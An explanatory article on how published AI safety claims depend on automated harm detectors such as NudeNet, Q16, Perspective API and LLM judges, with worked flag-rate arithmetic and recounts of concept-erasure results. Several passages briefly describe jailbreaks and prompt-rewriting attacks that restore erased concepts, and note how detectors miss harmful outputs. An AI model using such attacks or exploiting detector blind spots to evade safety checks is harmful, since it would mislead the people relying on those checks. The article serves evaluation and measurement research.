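# How much safety claims rest on automated harm classifiers, and how to validate them

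## How a detector turns model outputs into a safety score

Developers of generative AI models often claim that a change has made a model safer, and they usually support the claim by counting harmful outputs. They run the model on a list of prompts, then use a second program, called a detector, to label each resulting image or text harmful or harmless. The detector may be an image model that locates naked bodies, a program that scores rude language, or a language model instructed to grade answers. The share of outputs labeled harmful is the flag rate, and developers typically compare the flag rates before and after the change. Evaluations include thousands or even millions of outputs, so people check a small sample at most. The safety claim therefore depends on the accuracy of the detector's labels, and detectors err often enough to matter.

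### What the score should certify

Concept erasure changes an image model, or steers its generation, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept such as nudity or a painter's style. ESD, an early method, retrains part of the model so that its predictions move away from the concept, while UCE rewrites some of the model's weights with a formula, without gradual training. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) require that the new model produce none of the images the old model would have produced for prompts about the erased concept, and that it respond to all other prompts as before. They call detectors a feasible proxy for these two requirements. Detectors are only a proxy because the requirements cover every possible prompt, while a detector's count covers only the images generated from one list of prompts.

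Refusal training is the nearest equivalent for language models. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining, so that it refuses requests such as those for bomb-making instructions. Testers then send adversarial requests, many of them framed as fiction or role-play, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of those requests that produce an output a detector labels harmful. A low rate is supposed to show that the model withholds harmful content even from people who try to extract it.

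### One claim from prompts to percentage

A recent case of concept erasure shows each step from model outputs to a safety score. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) wanted to stop the image model Flux.1[schnell] from drawing nudity without altering its weights. They ran the model on 135 pairs of prompts such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity", averaged the differences in its internal activations, and subtracted that average during generation.

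The method was tested on I2P, the standard set of prompts likely to make a model produce unsafe images. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) built the set in *Safe Latent Diffusion* by searching Lexica, a collection of prompts that real users gave to the image model Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords related to hate, violence, sex and similar themes. The search matched the keywords to images rather than to the prompts' wording, so most of the 4,703 prompts look innocent, and a toxicity scorer marked only 1.5 percent of them as toxic. Each prompt comes with a fixed random seed so that the original and changed models can start from the same noise.

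Konovalova and colleagues generated the images with and without steering and ran notai.tech's *NudeNet*, an open-source nudity detector, over both sets. They counted every exposed body part that NudeNet reported with a confidence above 0.6. There were 612 such detections for the original model and 105 for the steered model, a fall of 83 percent. Readers tend to remember this kind of figure as "unsafe outputs fell by 83 percent".

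The 612 are detections, and one image can contribute several, so at most 13 percent of the 4,703 images contained anything NudeNet flagged. Two thirds of the detections (412) belong to a group that includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies along with buttocks and anuses, a list many readers would not have guessed from the word "nudity". Without that group, the count falls from 200 to 34, also a drop of 83 percent, so the relative claim holds in this case.

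The same paper reports an actual flag rate for a second test, which erased seven I2P categories at once. An image counted as inappropriate if another detector, Q16, flagged it or if NudeNet found any of nine exposed body parts, including feet. The rate fell from 40.63 to 14.04 percent. Schramowski and colleagues had combined the same two detectors in *Safe Latent Diffusion* but accepted only exposed genitalia from NudeNet, so the two papers' percentages of inappropriate images on I2P measure different things.

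Evaluations of text follow the same chain. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used the first halves of about 100,000 sentences from the web as prompts. The language model GPT-2 continued each prompt 25 times, and a continuation counted as toxic if the toxicity scorer Perspective API gave it a score of 0.5 or higher. After a harmless prompt, GPT-2 had a 48 percent chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25. Further training on non-toxic text reduced this to 23 percent. Here too, the size of the figure depends on the unit. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being flagged, 48 percent per prompt would correspond to about 2.6 percent per continuation, and 23 percent to about 1.0 percent.

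### How four kinds of detector work

NudeNet is an object detector that processes an image in one pass and returns a list of detections, each with a class name, a confidence between 0 and 1, and four numbers that define a box on the image. Its 18 classes include faces and covered body parts, so the evaluator has to decide which classes count as nudity. In a sample output from notai.tech's documentation, one image yields an exposed belly (0.85), a female face (0.80), two exposed breasts (0.80 and 0.77), an exposed armpit (0.70) and exposed female genitalia (0.68). Under the SHIFT rules, this image adds five to the count. A rule that counts only genitalia would flag the image at a threshold of 0.6 but classify it as safe at 0.7.

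Q16 judges the image as a whole and returns no boxes. It uses CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million captioned images, which turns an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers (an embedding) so that matching images and sentences have similar embeddings. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) embedded sentences of the form "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative". They kept CLIP frozen and adjusted the two embeddings by gradient descent until they best separated a set of labelled images. To classify a new image, Q16 computes the cosine similarity between its embedding and each of the two learned ones, then assigns the image the label of the closer one.

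What counts as "negative" therefore depends on the labelled images, which came from a database of pictures that 2,716 people had rated as morally good or bad. The resulting detector flags a wide range of images. When Schramowski and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs, it flagged about 40,500, with gas masks, guillotines and revolvers at the top of the list and many ticks and spiders further down. This breadth suited their purpose, because they had designed Q16 to help the makers of a dataset document its contents, with a person reviewing whatever it flagged. The I2P evaluations above count Q16's labels without that review.

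Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The API also scores insults, threats, profanity and other attributes separately. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the model, a transformer that works on raw bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary, which helps with misspellings and emoji. It was trained on 38 million comments labeled by people.

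A Perspective score is meant as a probability, though it is easy to misread as a measure of how toxic a comment is. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Gehman and colleagues also treated the score as a probability, citing Jigsaw's calibration, which fits scores to observed frequencies. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, a proportion found in hardly any real collection of text.

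In a set where half the comments are toxic, a score of 0.8 means that toxic comments get this score four times as often as harmless ones. If a model's outputs are toxic only 2 percent of the time and the four-to-one ratio still holds, the odds that an output scored 0.8 is toxic are (4 × 2) to 98, or a probability of about 7.5 percent. The score still ranks texts from less to more suspect, but an evaluator cannot read it as the chance that one of this model's outputs is harmful.

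Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation leaves out. The 20-token continuations in *RealToxicityPrompts* fit within that limit, but a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs is scored only on its opening. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

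An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader. The evaluator fills in a template with the original request, the tested model's response and a written rubric that defines what counts as harmful. The judge then generates a verdict, which might be a single word such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a grade from 1 to 5 with a short justification. A script extracts the verdict and adds it to the tally. Some evaluators prompt a general-purpose model to do the grading. Others fine-tune a smaller model on requests and responses that people have labelled, so part of the standard is in the judge's weights rather than in text that a reader could inspect.

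The score depends heavily on the rubric. Suppose a model agrees to explain how to make a poison but gives a recipe that could not work. The attack counts as a success if the rubric is based on whether the model refused, but as a failure if it is based on whether the answer would help someone do harm. An LLM judge also has a threshold. If it grades answers from 1 to 5, someone has to decide whether a 4 counts as harmful. If it gives one-word verdicts, the evaluator can compare the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe" and set the threshold anywhere. Taking the more likely word sets it at even odds.

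### The threshold and the four possible outcomes

To judge a detector, we need to know which outputs are harmful. In practice, this means people label them by hand using a chosen standard. The true rate is the share of outputs they label harmful. If they label 100 of 1,000 outputs harmful, the true rate is 10 percent. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens at three thresholds when a detector gives each of these outputs a score.

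| Threshold | Harmful and flagged (true positives) | Harmful and missed (false negatives) | Harmless but flagged (false positives) | Harmless and unflagged (true negatives) | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92 | 8 | 135 | 765 | 22.7% | 92% | 85% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 12.5% | 80% | 95% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 55 | 45 | 9 | 891 | 6.4% | 55% | 99% | 86% |

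At a threshold of 0.6, the detector catches 80 of the 100 harmful outputs, so its sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is 80 percent. It correctly leaves 855 of the 900 harmless outputs unflagged, which gives a specificity of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. Of the 125 outputs it flags, 80 are harmful, so its precision is 64 percent. Precision is far below specificity because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so even a 5 percent false positive rate produces 45 false positives.

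Raising the threshold can only lower the flag rate, with fewer false alarms and more misses. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the rate falls from 22.7 to 6.4 percent, a reduction of 72 percent, even though the outputs are the same. Evaluators therefore have to use the same threshold when comparing two models, and readers comparing two papers have to check that both used the same one. Readers often can't check this. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers who used Perspective chose thresholds study by study and frequently left them unreported. At some threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, the flag rate in this example would equal the true rate of 10 percent, but only because the number of false alarms would happen to equal the number of misses.

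### Measuring a model and blocking its outputs

The same programs also work as filters. Stable Diffusion ships with a safety checker, a detector that withholds images it flags after the model has generated them. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes a tool for news sites that, by default, rejects comments with a Perspective score above 0.8. A filter's operator sets the threshold by weighing annoyed users against harmful material that gets through, and each error affects a particular person. When a researcher uses a detector to measure a model, the errors affect the published rate instead.

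A filter doesn't change the model behind it, so claims that the model itself has become safer rest on measurement. Using the same detector to filter and to measure hides the harmful outputs it misses. If a company blocks every output that scores above 0.6, and an evaluator then tests the complete system with the same detector and threshold, the flag rate will be zero. With the detector in the table, 20 of the 875 outputs that reached users would still be harmful.

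## Which published safety claims depend on detectors

Claims that an image model no longer generates nudity depend almost completely on detectors. Claims that a language model resists harmful requests also depend heavily on them, because an LLM judge usually scores the answers. Claims that a model has lost dangerous knowledge often rest on exam questions with fixed answers, which need no detector. The effect of this dependence on published numbers is easiest to see in image research, because most researchers in that field use the same detector with different rules.

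### One nudity detector, several definitions of nudity

Six concept-erasure papers from 2026 use quite different methods. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) retrains one small part of the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to erase nudity without erasing harmless things that appear alongside it, such as people. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains with reference images as well as prompts. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) pulls the model's predictions toward those for a safe prompt and pushes them away from those for an unsafe one. *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and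 steers a newer type of model that starts with a tiny image and refines it at larger and larger sizes. The sixth is *SHIFT*, whose nudity count the previous section followed step by step.

All six papers use NudeNet to measure nudity, a practice Lee and colleagues describe as widely adopted. The papers differ in the confidence they require, the exposed body parts they count and the unit they report.

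| Paper | Threshold | Exposed body parts that count | Main unit | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 0.45 | Breasts and genitalia of both sexes; on most prompt sets also buttocks and anus | Share of images | A vision-language model grades the images |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.6 | Breasts and genitalia of both sexes, buttocks, anus, feet, armpits, belly | Detections | Ten people rate 20 groups of images |
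| Konovalova and colleagues | 0.6 | The same nine | Detections | Q16 for other harms; people label glasses, hats and smiles |
| Li and colleagues | 0.6 | The same nine | Share of successful prompts | Other classifiers for objects and art styles |
| Grebe and colleagues | 0.6 | A list taken from an earlier paper | Share of images | Q16 for gore; Gemini 2.5 Flash for celebrities and cartoon characters |
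| Kim and colleagues | 0.75 | Female breasts and genitalia, buttocks, anus | Share of images | People label harmless concepts |

These rules classify ordinary pictures differently. A shirtless man counts as nudity for Lee and colleagues but not for Kim and colleagues. A naked man seen from the front doesn't count for Kim and colleagues either, because their list leaves out male genitalia. A woman in a sleeveless top can count under any of the nine-part lists, which include armpits, but not under either of the shorter lists.

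The counting rules can also change within a paper. Lee and colleagues count four body parts on the full I2P prompt set and six on the others, including a 931-prompt subset of I2P. Wang and colleagues count nine in their main test. When they attack their own method with adversarial prompts, they report only what they call the most sensitive attributes, and the total falls from 101 to 8 under one attack and from 84 to 14 under another. These totals exclude feet, armpits and bellies, which make up most of the detections in the main test.

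Claims about resistance to attack also depend on NudeNet. Ring-A-Bell is a method for rewriting prompts so that they bring back an erased concept. Lee and colleagues report that one set of its prompts succeeded 95.79 percent of the time against the original Stable Diffusion and never against a model edited with one version of their method. An attack counted as successful if NudeNet found a listed body part with a confidence above 0.45. Kim and colleagues generated 440 images from 88 explicit I2P prompts after erasure, and NudeNet flagged none. When they used an attack that learns a new "word" for the erased concept from example images, NudeNet flagged 49 images (11.14 percent). These attacks make the test harder, but an image that NudeNet misses still counts as a successful defense.

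The name "NudeNet" refers to more than one program. Konovalova and colleagues specify version 3.4.2 with its bundled 320n model, while Wang and colleagues link to a copy in another developer's repository. Reproducing a count requires the software version as well as the threshold and the list.

### Three measurements of the same erasure methods

Three of the papers report results for the same image model, FLUX.1[dev], and test some of the same older erasure methods on it, so comparing them shows how far a published reduction depends on how it was measured. CA, one of the older methods, redirects an unwanted concept toward a more generic one. EraseAnything was designed for FLUX-type models. In the table, the figures from Konovalova and colleagues are detections on the full I2P set. The other figures are percentages of images, on the full set for Lee and colleagues and on its 931-prompt nudity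 subset for Grebe and colleagues. The reductions in brackets are calculated from the published figures.

| Method on FLUX.1[dev] | Konovalova and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Grebe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 4.49% | 20.20% |
| ESD | 506 (−16%) | 2.93% (−35%) | 17.62% (−13%) |
| CA | 344 (−43%) | 1.83% (−59%) | 12.43% (−38%) |
| EraseAnything | 199 (−67%) | 2.64% (−41%) | 17.73% (−12%) |
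| UCE | 173 (−71%) | 3.27% (−27%) | 18.69% (−7%) |

UCE is the best of the four methods in the first column and the worst in the other two. Konovalova and colleagues took their figures for the older methods from the EraseAnything paper, so the 67 percent reduction for EraseAnything comes from its own developers. Grebe and colleagues tested the checkpoint those developers released and found a 12 percent reduction.

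The list of body parts explains little of this. If we remove feet, armpits, bellies, buttocks and anuses from the first column, UCE still cuts the count from 199 to 51, or 74 percent. The columns also differ in prompts, thresholds and units, and each team may have run the older methods with different settings. The published totals aren't enough to separate these causes. A claim such as "UCE removes 71 percent of nudity from FLUX" therefore applies only to the experiment that produced it, even though both experiments used NudeNet.

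### Recounting the ScaleErasure table

The list of body parts does decide the result in one case. Wang and colleagues adapted several older methods to Infinity-2B, the model they wanted to make safer, and ran each version on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P. Their appendix gives the detections for every body part, so anyone can recount them with a different list.

| Exposed body part | Original model | After UCE |
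|---|---|---|
| Armpits | 485 | 104 |
| Belly | 195 | 162 |
| Feet | 31 | 22 |
| Buttocks | 17 | 19 |
| Female breasts | 283 | 303 |
| Female genitalia | 2 | 13 |
| Male breasts | 28 | 13 |
| Male genitalia | 1 | 9 |
| Anus | 0 | 1 |
| **All nine** | **1,042** | **646** |
| **Last six only** | **331** | **358** |

If we count all nine body parts, UCE appears to reduce nudity by 38 percent. Without armpits, bellies and feet, detections rise by 8 percent. Armpits alone account for 381 of the 396 detections that disappeared. If we count only genitalia, as *Safe Latent Diffusion* did, detections rise from 3 to 22.

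The rise from 331 to 358 is too small to show that UCE made the model worse. Even if every detection were independent, two counts of this size would typically differ by about 26 by chance, and these differ by 27. Detections in the same image aren't independent, so chance is an even more likely explanation. The result also comes from an adaptation of UCE to a kind of model it wasn't designed for. But the six-part count doesn't support the idea that UCE reduced explicit nudity here, while the nine-part total seems to support it strongly.

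The same recount is possible for the other methods. RECE extends UCE by searching for traces of the concept that remain after the first edit and removing them. SLD is the steering method from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, used here at medium and strong settings. ESD-u and ESD-x retrain different parts of the model.

| Method | Nine body parts | Change | Six body parts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,042 | | 331 | |
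| ScaleErasure | 182 | −83% | 47 | −86% |
| ESD-u | 296 | −72% | 91 | −73% |
| ESD-x | 466 | −55% | 165 | −50% |
| SLD-strong | 474 | −55% | 167 | −50% |
| RECE | 549 | −47% | 294 | −11% |
| UCE | 646 | −38% | 358 | +8% |
| SLD-medium | 744 | −29% | 225 | −32% |

The paper's main conclusion holds, since ScaleErasure has the lowest count on both lists, but the ranking below it changes. SLD-medium is last when nine body parts are counted and beats RECE and UCE when six are counted. For most methods, as with SHIFT, the two reductions are within a few percentage points of each other. Readers can't tell in advance which methods will be exceptions, so papers need to publish the count for each body part. Wang and colleagues did this, and their main table also shows separately that female detections rose from 285 to 316 under UCE.

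### What the second checks add

Some of the six papers add another kind of evidence, though it often answers a different question from the NudeNet count.

Lee and colleagues worried about NudeNet's biases and false positives, so they also scored each image with InternVL2.5-8B, a model that reads both images and text. They gave it a written policy and a scale from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (no prohibited content), then averaged the scores for each erasure method. RECE performs about as well as one version of their own method under NudeNet but worse under InternVL2.5-8B. The choice of detector can therefore affect which method looks better, but this comparison doesn't show which detector is right. The policy also covers violence, hate and illegal activity, so the average scores don't measure nudity alone. In one published example, the model gives a 1 to a picture of a white nude statue, which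 many people would not consider a severe violation.

Wang and colleagues asked ten people to score seven methods on 20 groups of images. For erasing the unwanted concept, ScaleErasure received 876 of 1,000 possible points, SLD-strong 759 and SLD-medium 734. SLD-medium came third even though it had the most NudeNet detections of any method on the nine-part list. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 20 groups also included cartoon characters, art styles and violence. So we can't tell from the scores how many nude images NudeNet missed or how many clothed people it flagged. To measure those errors, people would have to label individual images for nudity and compare their labels with the detector's.

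Grebe and colleagues used a different detector, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to recognize celebrities and cartoon characters. They first confirmed that it identified the intended figure in over 99 percent of 100 images from the original model. This is useful evidence of Gemini's sensitivity on clear portraits, but it doesn't show how often Gemini recognizes a face that erasure has partly altered, or names a celebrity who isn't there.

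The same paper counts flagged images correctly but overstates suppression because it ignores the baseline. On 100 images from plain prompts such as "a photo of a naked person", NudeNet flagged 73 after UCE and 10 after GEM. Grebe and colleagues conclude that UCE suppressed explicit content in only 27 cases and GEM in 90. But NudeNet flagged only 77 images from the original model, so both suppression figures are too high by 23. Relative to that baseline, UCE reduced the number of flagged images by 4 and GEM by 67, which is still a large advantage for GEM.

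### Objects, styles and violence

Most other erasure claims also depend on detectors. Li and colleagues use CLIP to decide whether an image still contains a gun, a church or a tench (a freshwater fish), and a separate classifier to recognize Van Gogh's style. Kim and colleagues count a Van Gogh or a tench as present if it is among a classifier's three most likely labels. This works like a lower threshold than counting only the top label. Lee and colleagues use UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with a classifier trained to recognize its styles and objects.

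For gore, Grebe and colleagues rely on Q16, which flags a broad range of "negative" images, as the previous section described. On prompts containing the word "blood", Q16 flagged 83.93 percent of the original model's images and 50.77 percent after GEM. On simpler prompts such as "a photo of bloody gore", the flag rate fell from 100 percent to zero, so reporting only this second test would make the problem seem solved.

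These classifiers also measure the damage that erasure does. Li and colleagues, for example, check whether a model that can no longer draw guns can still draw cameras. For the original Stable Diffusion, 92.54 percent of the camera images passed. The figure was 92.06 percent after their own method and 39.68 percent after Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses reference images. So when a paper claims to have removed a concept precisely, it often relies on detectors to show both that the unwanted concept is gone and that related concepts remain.

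### From toxicity scores to LLM judges

The most common safety figure for language models was once a toxicity rate. *RealToxicityPrompts* made Perspective API the usual tool for measuring it, and HELM, a broad benchmark that Stanford researchers launched in 2022, used Perspective to report toxicity alongside accuracy, bias and other measures. Those results are now mainly of historical interest because they measure how often models continued a text rudely, whereas chatbot developers worry more about whether a model will help someone do harm. Politely worded instructions for making a weapon would get a low toxicity score. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, after which researchers will no longer be able to score new models on the old scale.

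Attack success rates and refusal rates are now the main measures of safety, and LLM judges produce most of them. Early studies of adversarial prompts often searched the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted an attack as successful if none appeared. That search is also a detector, but a crude one, since a model can apologize and then comply. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests from 2024, instead uses a fine-tuned language model to decide whether an answer carries out the request. For copyrighted text, a program compares the output with the original.

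HELM Safety, which the Stanford group behind HELM released in 2024, combines five tests. Two LLM judges grade the answers in four of them. The fifth is a multiple-choice test of social bias that a program can mark against an answer key. A reader who sees only an average over the five can't tell how much of it came from the judges' grades.

Developers also use automated graders in their own safety reports. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model includes a score named "not_unsafe", the share of answers that an automated grader rated acceptable under OpenAI's policies. In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had done worse than its predecessor on automated tests of text safety, and attributed part of the decline to false positives. That may well be right, but readers need the grader's false positive rate to know how much of the decline it explains. False positives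 could also distort an apparent improvement, but developers have less reason to look for them when scores improve.

### Claims that do not need a detector

Several important kinds of safety evidence don't involve a harm classifier, including question-answering tests of whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues borrowed part of their image method from RMU, a technique for making language models forget such knowledge. RMU's developers tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should get about 25 percent right. To mark an answer, a program only has to compare a letter with the key. The test has other weaknesses. For example, a model badly damaged by erasure will get the same score, so researchers have to check that it can still answer harmless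 questions.

Expert testing is another source of evidence. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, with or without the model's help, and experts graded the plans. Red-teamers who get around a model's safeguards also provide evidence that doesn't depend on a flag rate, as long as a person has confirmed that the output is harmful. A single confirmed failure disproves a claim that a model never produces a certain kind of output, but it can't show how common such failures are.

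People can also check the images themselves when there are few enough. Konovalova and colleagues had two annotators look for glasses, hats and smiles in 120 images per concept, without telling them which images came from the steered model. At the strongest setting, the share of judgments that found glasses fell from 93.2 to 52.2 percent, hats from 90.0 to 47.8 percent and smiles from 71.8 to 47.4 percent. Detector error doesn't affect these figures, but they concern small objects and can't replace the missing human labels on nudity.

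Kim and colleagues tested an automated score based on CLIP against human counts. People recorded whether images from several edited models still showed harmless concepts, such as a person after the erasure of nudity. The scores and the counts had a correlation of 0.905. The main exception was a method called STEREO, whose figures were present but so degraded that people could barely recognize them. CLIP scored it lower than the human counts did. A high correlation means that the two measures rise and fall together across models, not that the automated rate equals the human one. A detector that always found half of the people would correlate perfectly with the human counts.

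## How detector errors distort a reported rate

If a detector missed half of all harmful outputs but never raised a false alarm, every flag rate would be half the true rate, and the percentage reduction between two models would still be correct. But real detectors also flag harmless outputs, and these false alarms continue even when a model becomes safer. The same detector can therefore overstate the harm rate of a safe model and understate that of an unsafe one.

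### The flag-rate equation

Every flagged output is either harmful or harmless, so we can work out the two groups separately and add them:

**flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

The first product is the share of all outputs that are harmful and flagged. The second is the share that are harmless but flagged, which equals the false positive rate (1 − specificity) times the share of harmless outputs.

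Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe a survey in which 5.3 percent of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After allowing for the test's errors, they estimate that 2.4 percent had the virus.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. A developer uses it to score 10,000 outputs from a model before and after safety training, which reduces the true rate of harmful outputs from 40 percent to 1 percent.

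| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 4,000 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged (90%) | 3,600 | 90 |
| Harmless outputs | 6,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmless but flagged (5%) | 300 | 495 |
| All flagged outputs | 3,900 | 585 |
| **True rate** | **40%** | **1%** |
| **Flag rate** | **39%** | **5.85%** |
| Precision | 92% | 15% |

The first flag rate is almost right because the 300 false alarms nearly offset the 400 misses. The second is almost six times the true rate. The developer would report an 85 percent reduction in harmful outputs when the real reduction was 97.5 percent.

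### A floor under the flag rate

The equation is easier to interpret if we collect the terms that contain the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

**flag rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate**

J is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For the detector above it is 0.85, so the flag rate is 5 percent plus 0.85 times the true rate. A model that never produced anything harmful would still have a flag rate of about 5 percent. Eliminating all harmful output would therefore lower the flag rate only from 39 to about 5 percent, a reduction of 87 percent.

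The flag rate also has a ceiling, which is the detector's sensitivity. The flag rate is correct only at the true rate where misses and false alarms balance. For this detector, that balance point is one third, so the flag rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. The balance point can be much higher. In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the false positive rate is 30 percent and the miss rate is 10 percent, so the flag rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 75 percent.

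The floor makes it hard to tell very safe models apart. If one model's true rate is 1 percent and another's is 0.1 percent, the detector in our example gives flag rates of 5.85 and 5.09 percent. The second flag rate is only 13 percent lower than the first, even though the true rates differ tenfold, and random variation can easily hide a difference that small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, an evaluator would need about 14,000 outputs from each model, compared with about 1,100 if the labels were perfect.

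Readers can also use the floor to check whether published error rates are plausible. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, which are rewordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Compared with human labels, its LLM judges missed 16.4 percent of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. At those error rates, the flag rate should never be much below 37.9 percent, even for a perfectly safe model. Yet the benchmark reports unsafe-response rates of 11.08 percent without jailbreaks and 18.65 percent with them.

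The judges must therefore have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's outputs than on the 859 responses that people labelled, so readers can't use the published error rates to work out how far the two reported rates are from the truth. One possible reason for the difference is that all the labelled responses came from jailbreak attempts, which Maple and colleagues describe as harder to judge than responses to plain requests.

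### Why most flags become false alarms as a model gets safer

Safety training leaves fewer harmful outputs for the detector to find and slightly more harmless ones for it to flag by mistake. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, therefore falls even if the detector works as well as before. In our example, two thirds of flags are correct when 10 percent of outputs are harmful. That share drops to about half when 5 percent are harmful, 15 percent when 1 percent are, and less than 2 percent when 0.1 percent are.

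The share of flags that are correct depends on the true rate and on how much more often the detector flags a harmful output than a harmless one. Here it flags 90 percent of harmful outputs and 5 percent of harmless ones, a ratio of 18. At a true rate of 1 percent, there are 99 harmless outputs for every harmful one, so false alarms outnumber correct flags 99 to 18. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the ratio would have to be 99 or more. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives this requirement for tools that predict violent crime. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity would need a specificity above 99 percent to meet it.

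Few detectors are that good. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, gives an example from outside safety. If 2 percent of citations were faulty, roughly 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would actually be valid.

When a harm is rare, false positives can distort its reported rate much more than misses can. A detector that misses 10 percent of harmful outputs lowers the rate by at most a tenth, but false positives can multiply it many times over. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use a language model at Pinterest to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, they calculate that at a true rate of 0.1 percent, a labeler with 90 percent sensitivity and a 0.1 percent false positive rate would produce a rate 90 percent too high. They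 therefore write their prompts to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

When Pinterest's experts review false alarms, they usually find material that falls just short of breaking a rule. In such cases, a high flag rate may still point to something unpleasant, but it isn't the rate of the harm that the policy defines.

Because precision depends on the true rate, a developer can't measure it on one model and apply it to another. Suppose the developer in our example checks flagged outputs from the original model and finds that 92 percent are harmful. Multiplying the safer model's flag rate of 5.85 percent by 0.92 gives an estimated true rate of 5.4 percent, more than five times the actual rate. If most of the safer model's flagged outputs turn out to be false alarms, that doesn't mean the detector has become worse.

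### How an unsafe model can look safe

A detector with low sensitivity can make the reported rate of harm too low. If it catches only 20 percent of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one, a model that produces harmful outputs half the time will have a flag rate of 10 percent.

*YouthSafe* (2025) tested several detectors on conversations that might put young people at risk. OpenAI's Moderation API had a precision of 91 percent but caught only 4.6 percent of the risky material. At that sensitivity, it would flag 4.6 percent of answers from a model whose every answer was risky, which is less than the 5.85 percent our example detector flags for a model that is harmful 1 percent of the time. The API's high precision does not reveal this problem, because precision depends only on the outputs a detector flags.

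A flag rate of zero doesn't mean that a model is safe. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them, such as problems with the cart or with confirming an order. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the software didn't use these notes. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot gave no response, crashed or broke a fixed rule. The sensitivity in our equation is that of the whole process, including the script that turns the judge's answer into a flag.

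When a detector flags nothing, we can't tell how much harm it missed without a separate estimate of its sensitivity. In Kim and colleagues' erasure test, NudeNet flagged none of 440 images. By a standard rule of thumb, if the images were independent, the underlying flag rate is probably below 3/440, or 0.7 percent. If NudeNet caught 90 percent of the nudity that remained after erasure, the true rate would probably be below 0.8 percent. If it caught only 10 percent, the true rate could be almost 7 percent. The real limits are higher, because the images came from only 88 prompts and so weren't independent.

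### When errors cancel in a comparison

When the same detector scores two models, its errors partly cancel in the comparison if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models' outputs. Both flag rates then contain the same floor, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves J times the true difference. In our example, the flag rate falls by 33.15 percentage points, which is 0.85 times the true fall of 39 points. As long as J is positive and the samples are large enough, the safer model will have the lower flag rate.

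Ratios and percentage reductions don't benefit in the same way, because the floor stays in both numbers. They are correct only if the detector has perfect specificity. The MLCommons benchmark grades most models by such a ratio, dividing each model's unsafe-response rate by that of a reference model. Maple and colleagues intend the division to absorb part of the error that all models share. But if the reference model has a true rate of 1 percent and another model has a true rate of 4 percent, the true ratio is 4, which would earn the second model a "Poor" grade. With our example detector, the flag rates are 5.85 and 8.4 percent, so the ratio is 1.4 and the grade is "Good".

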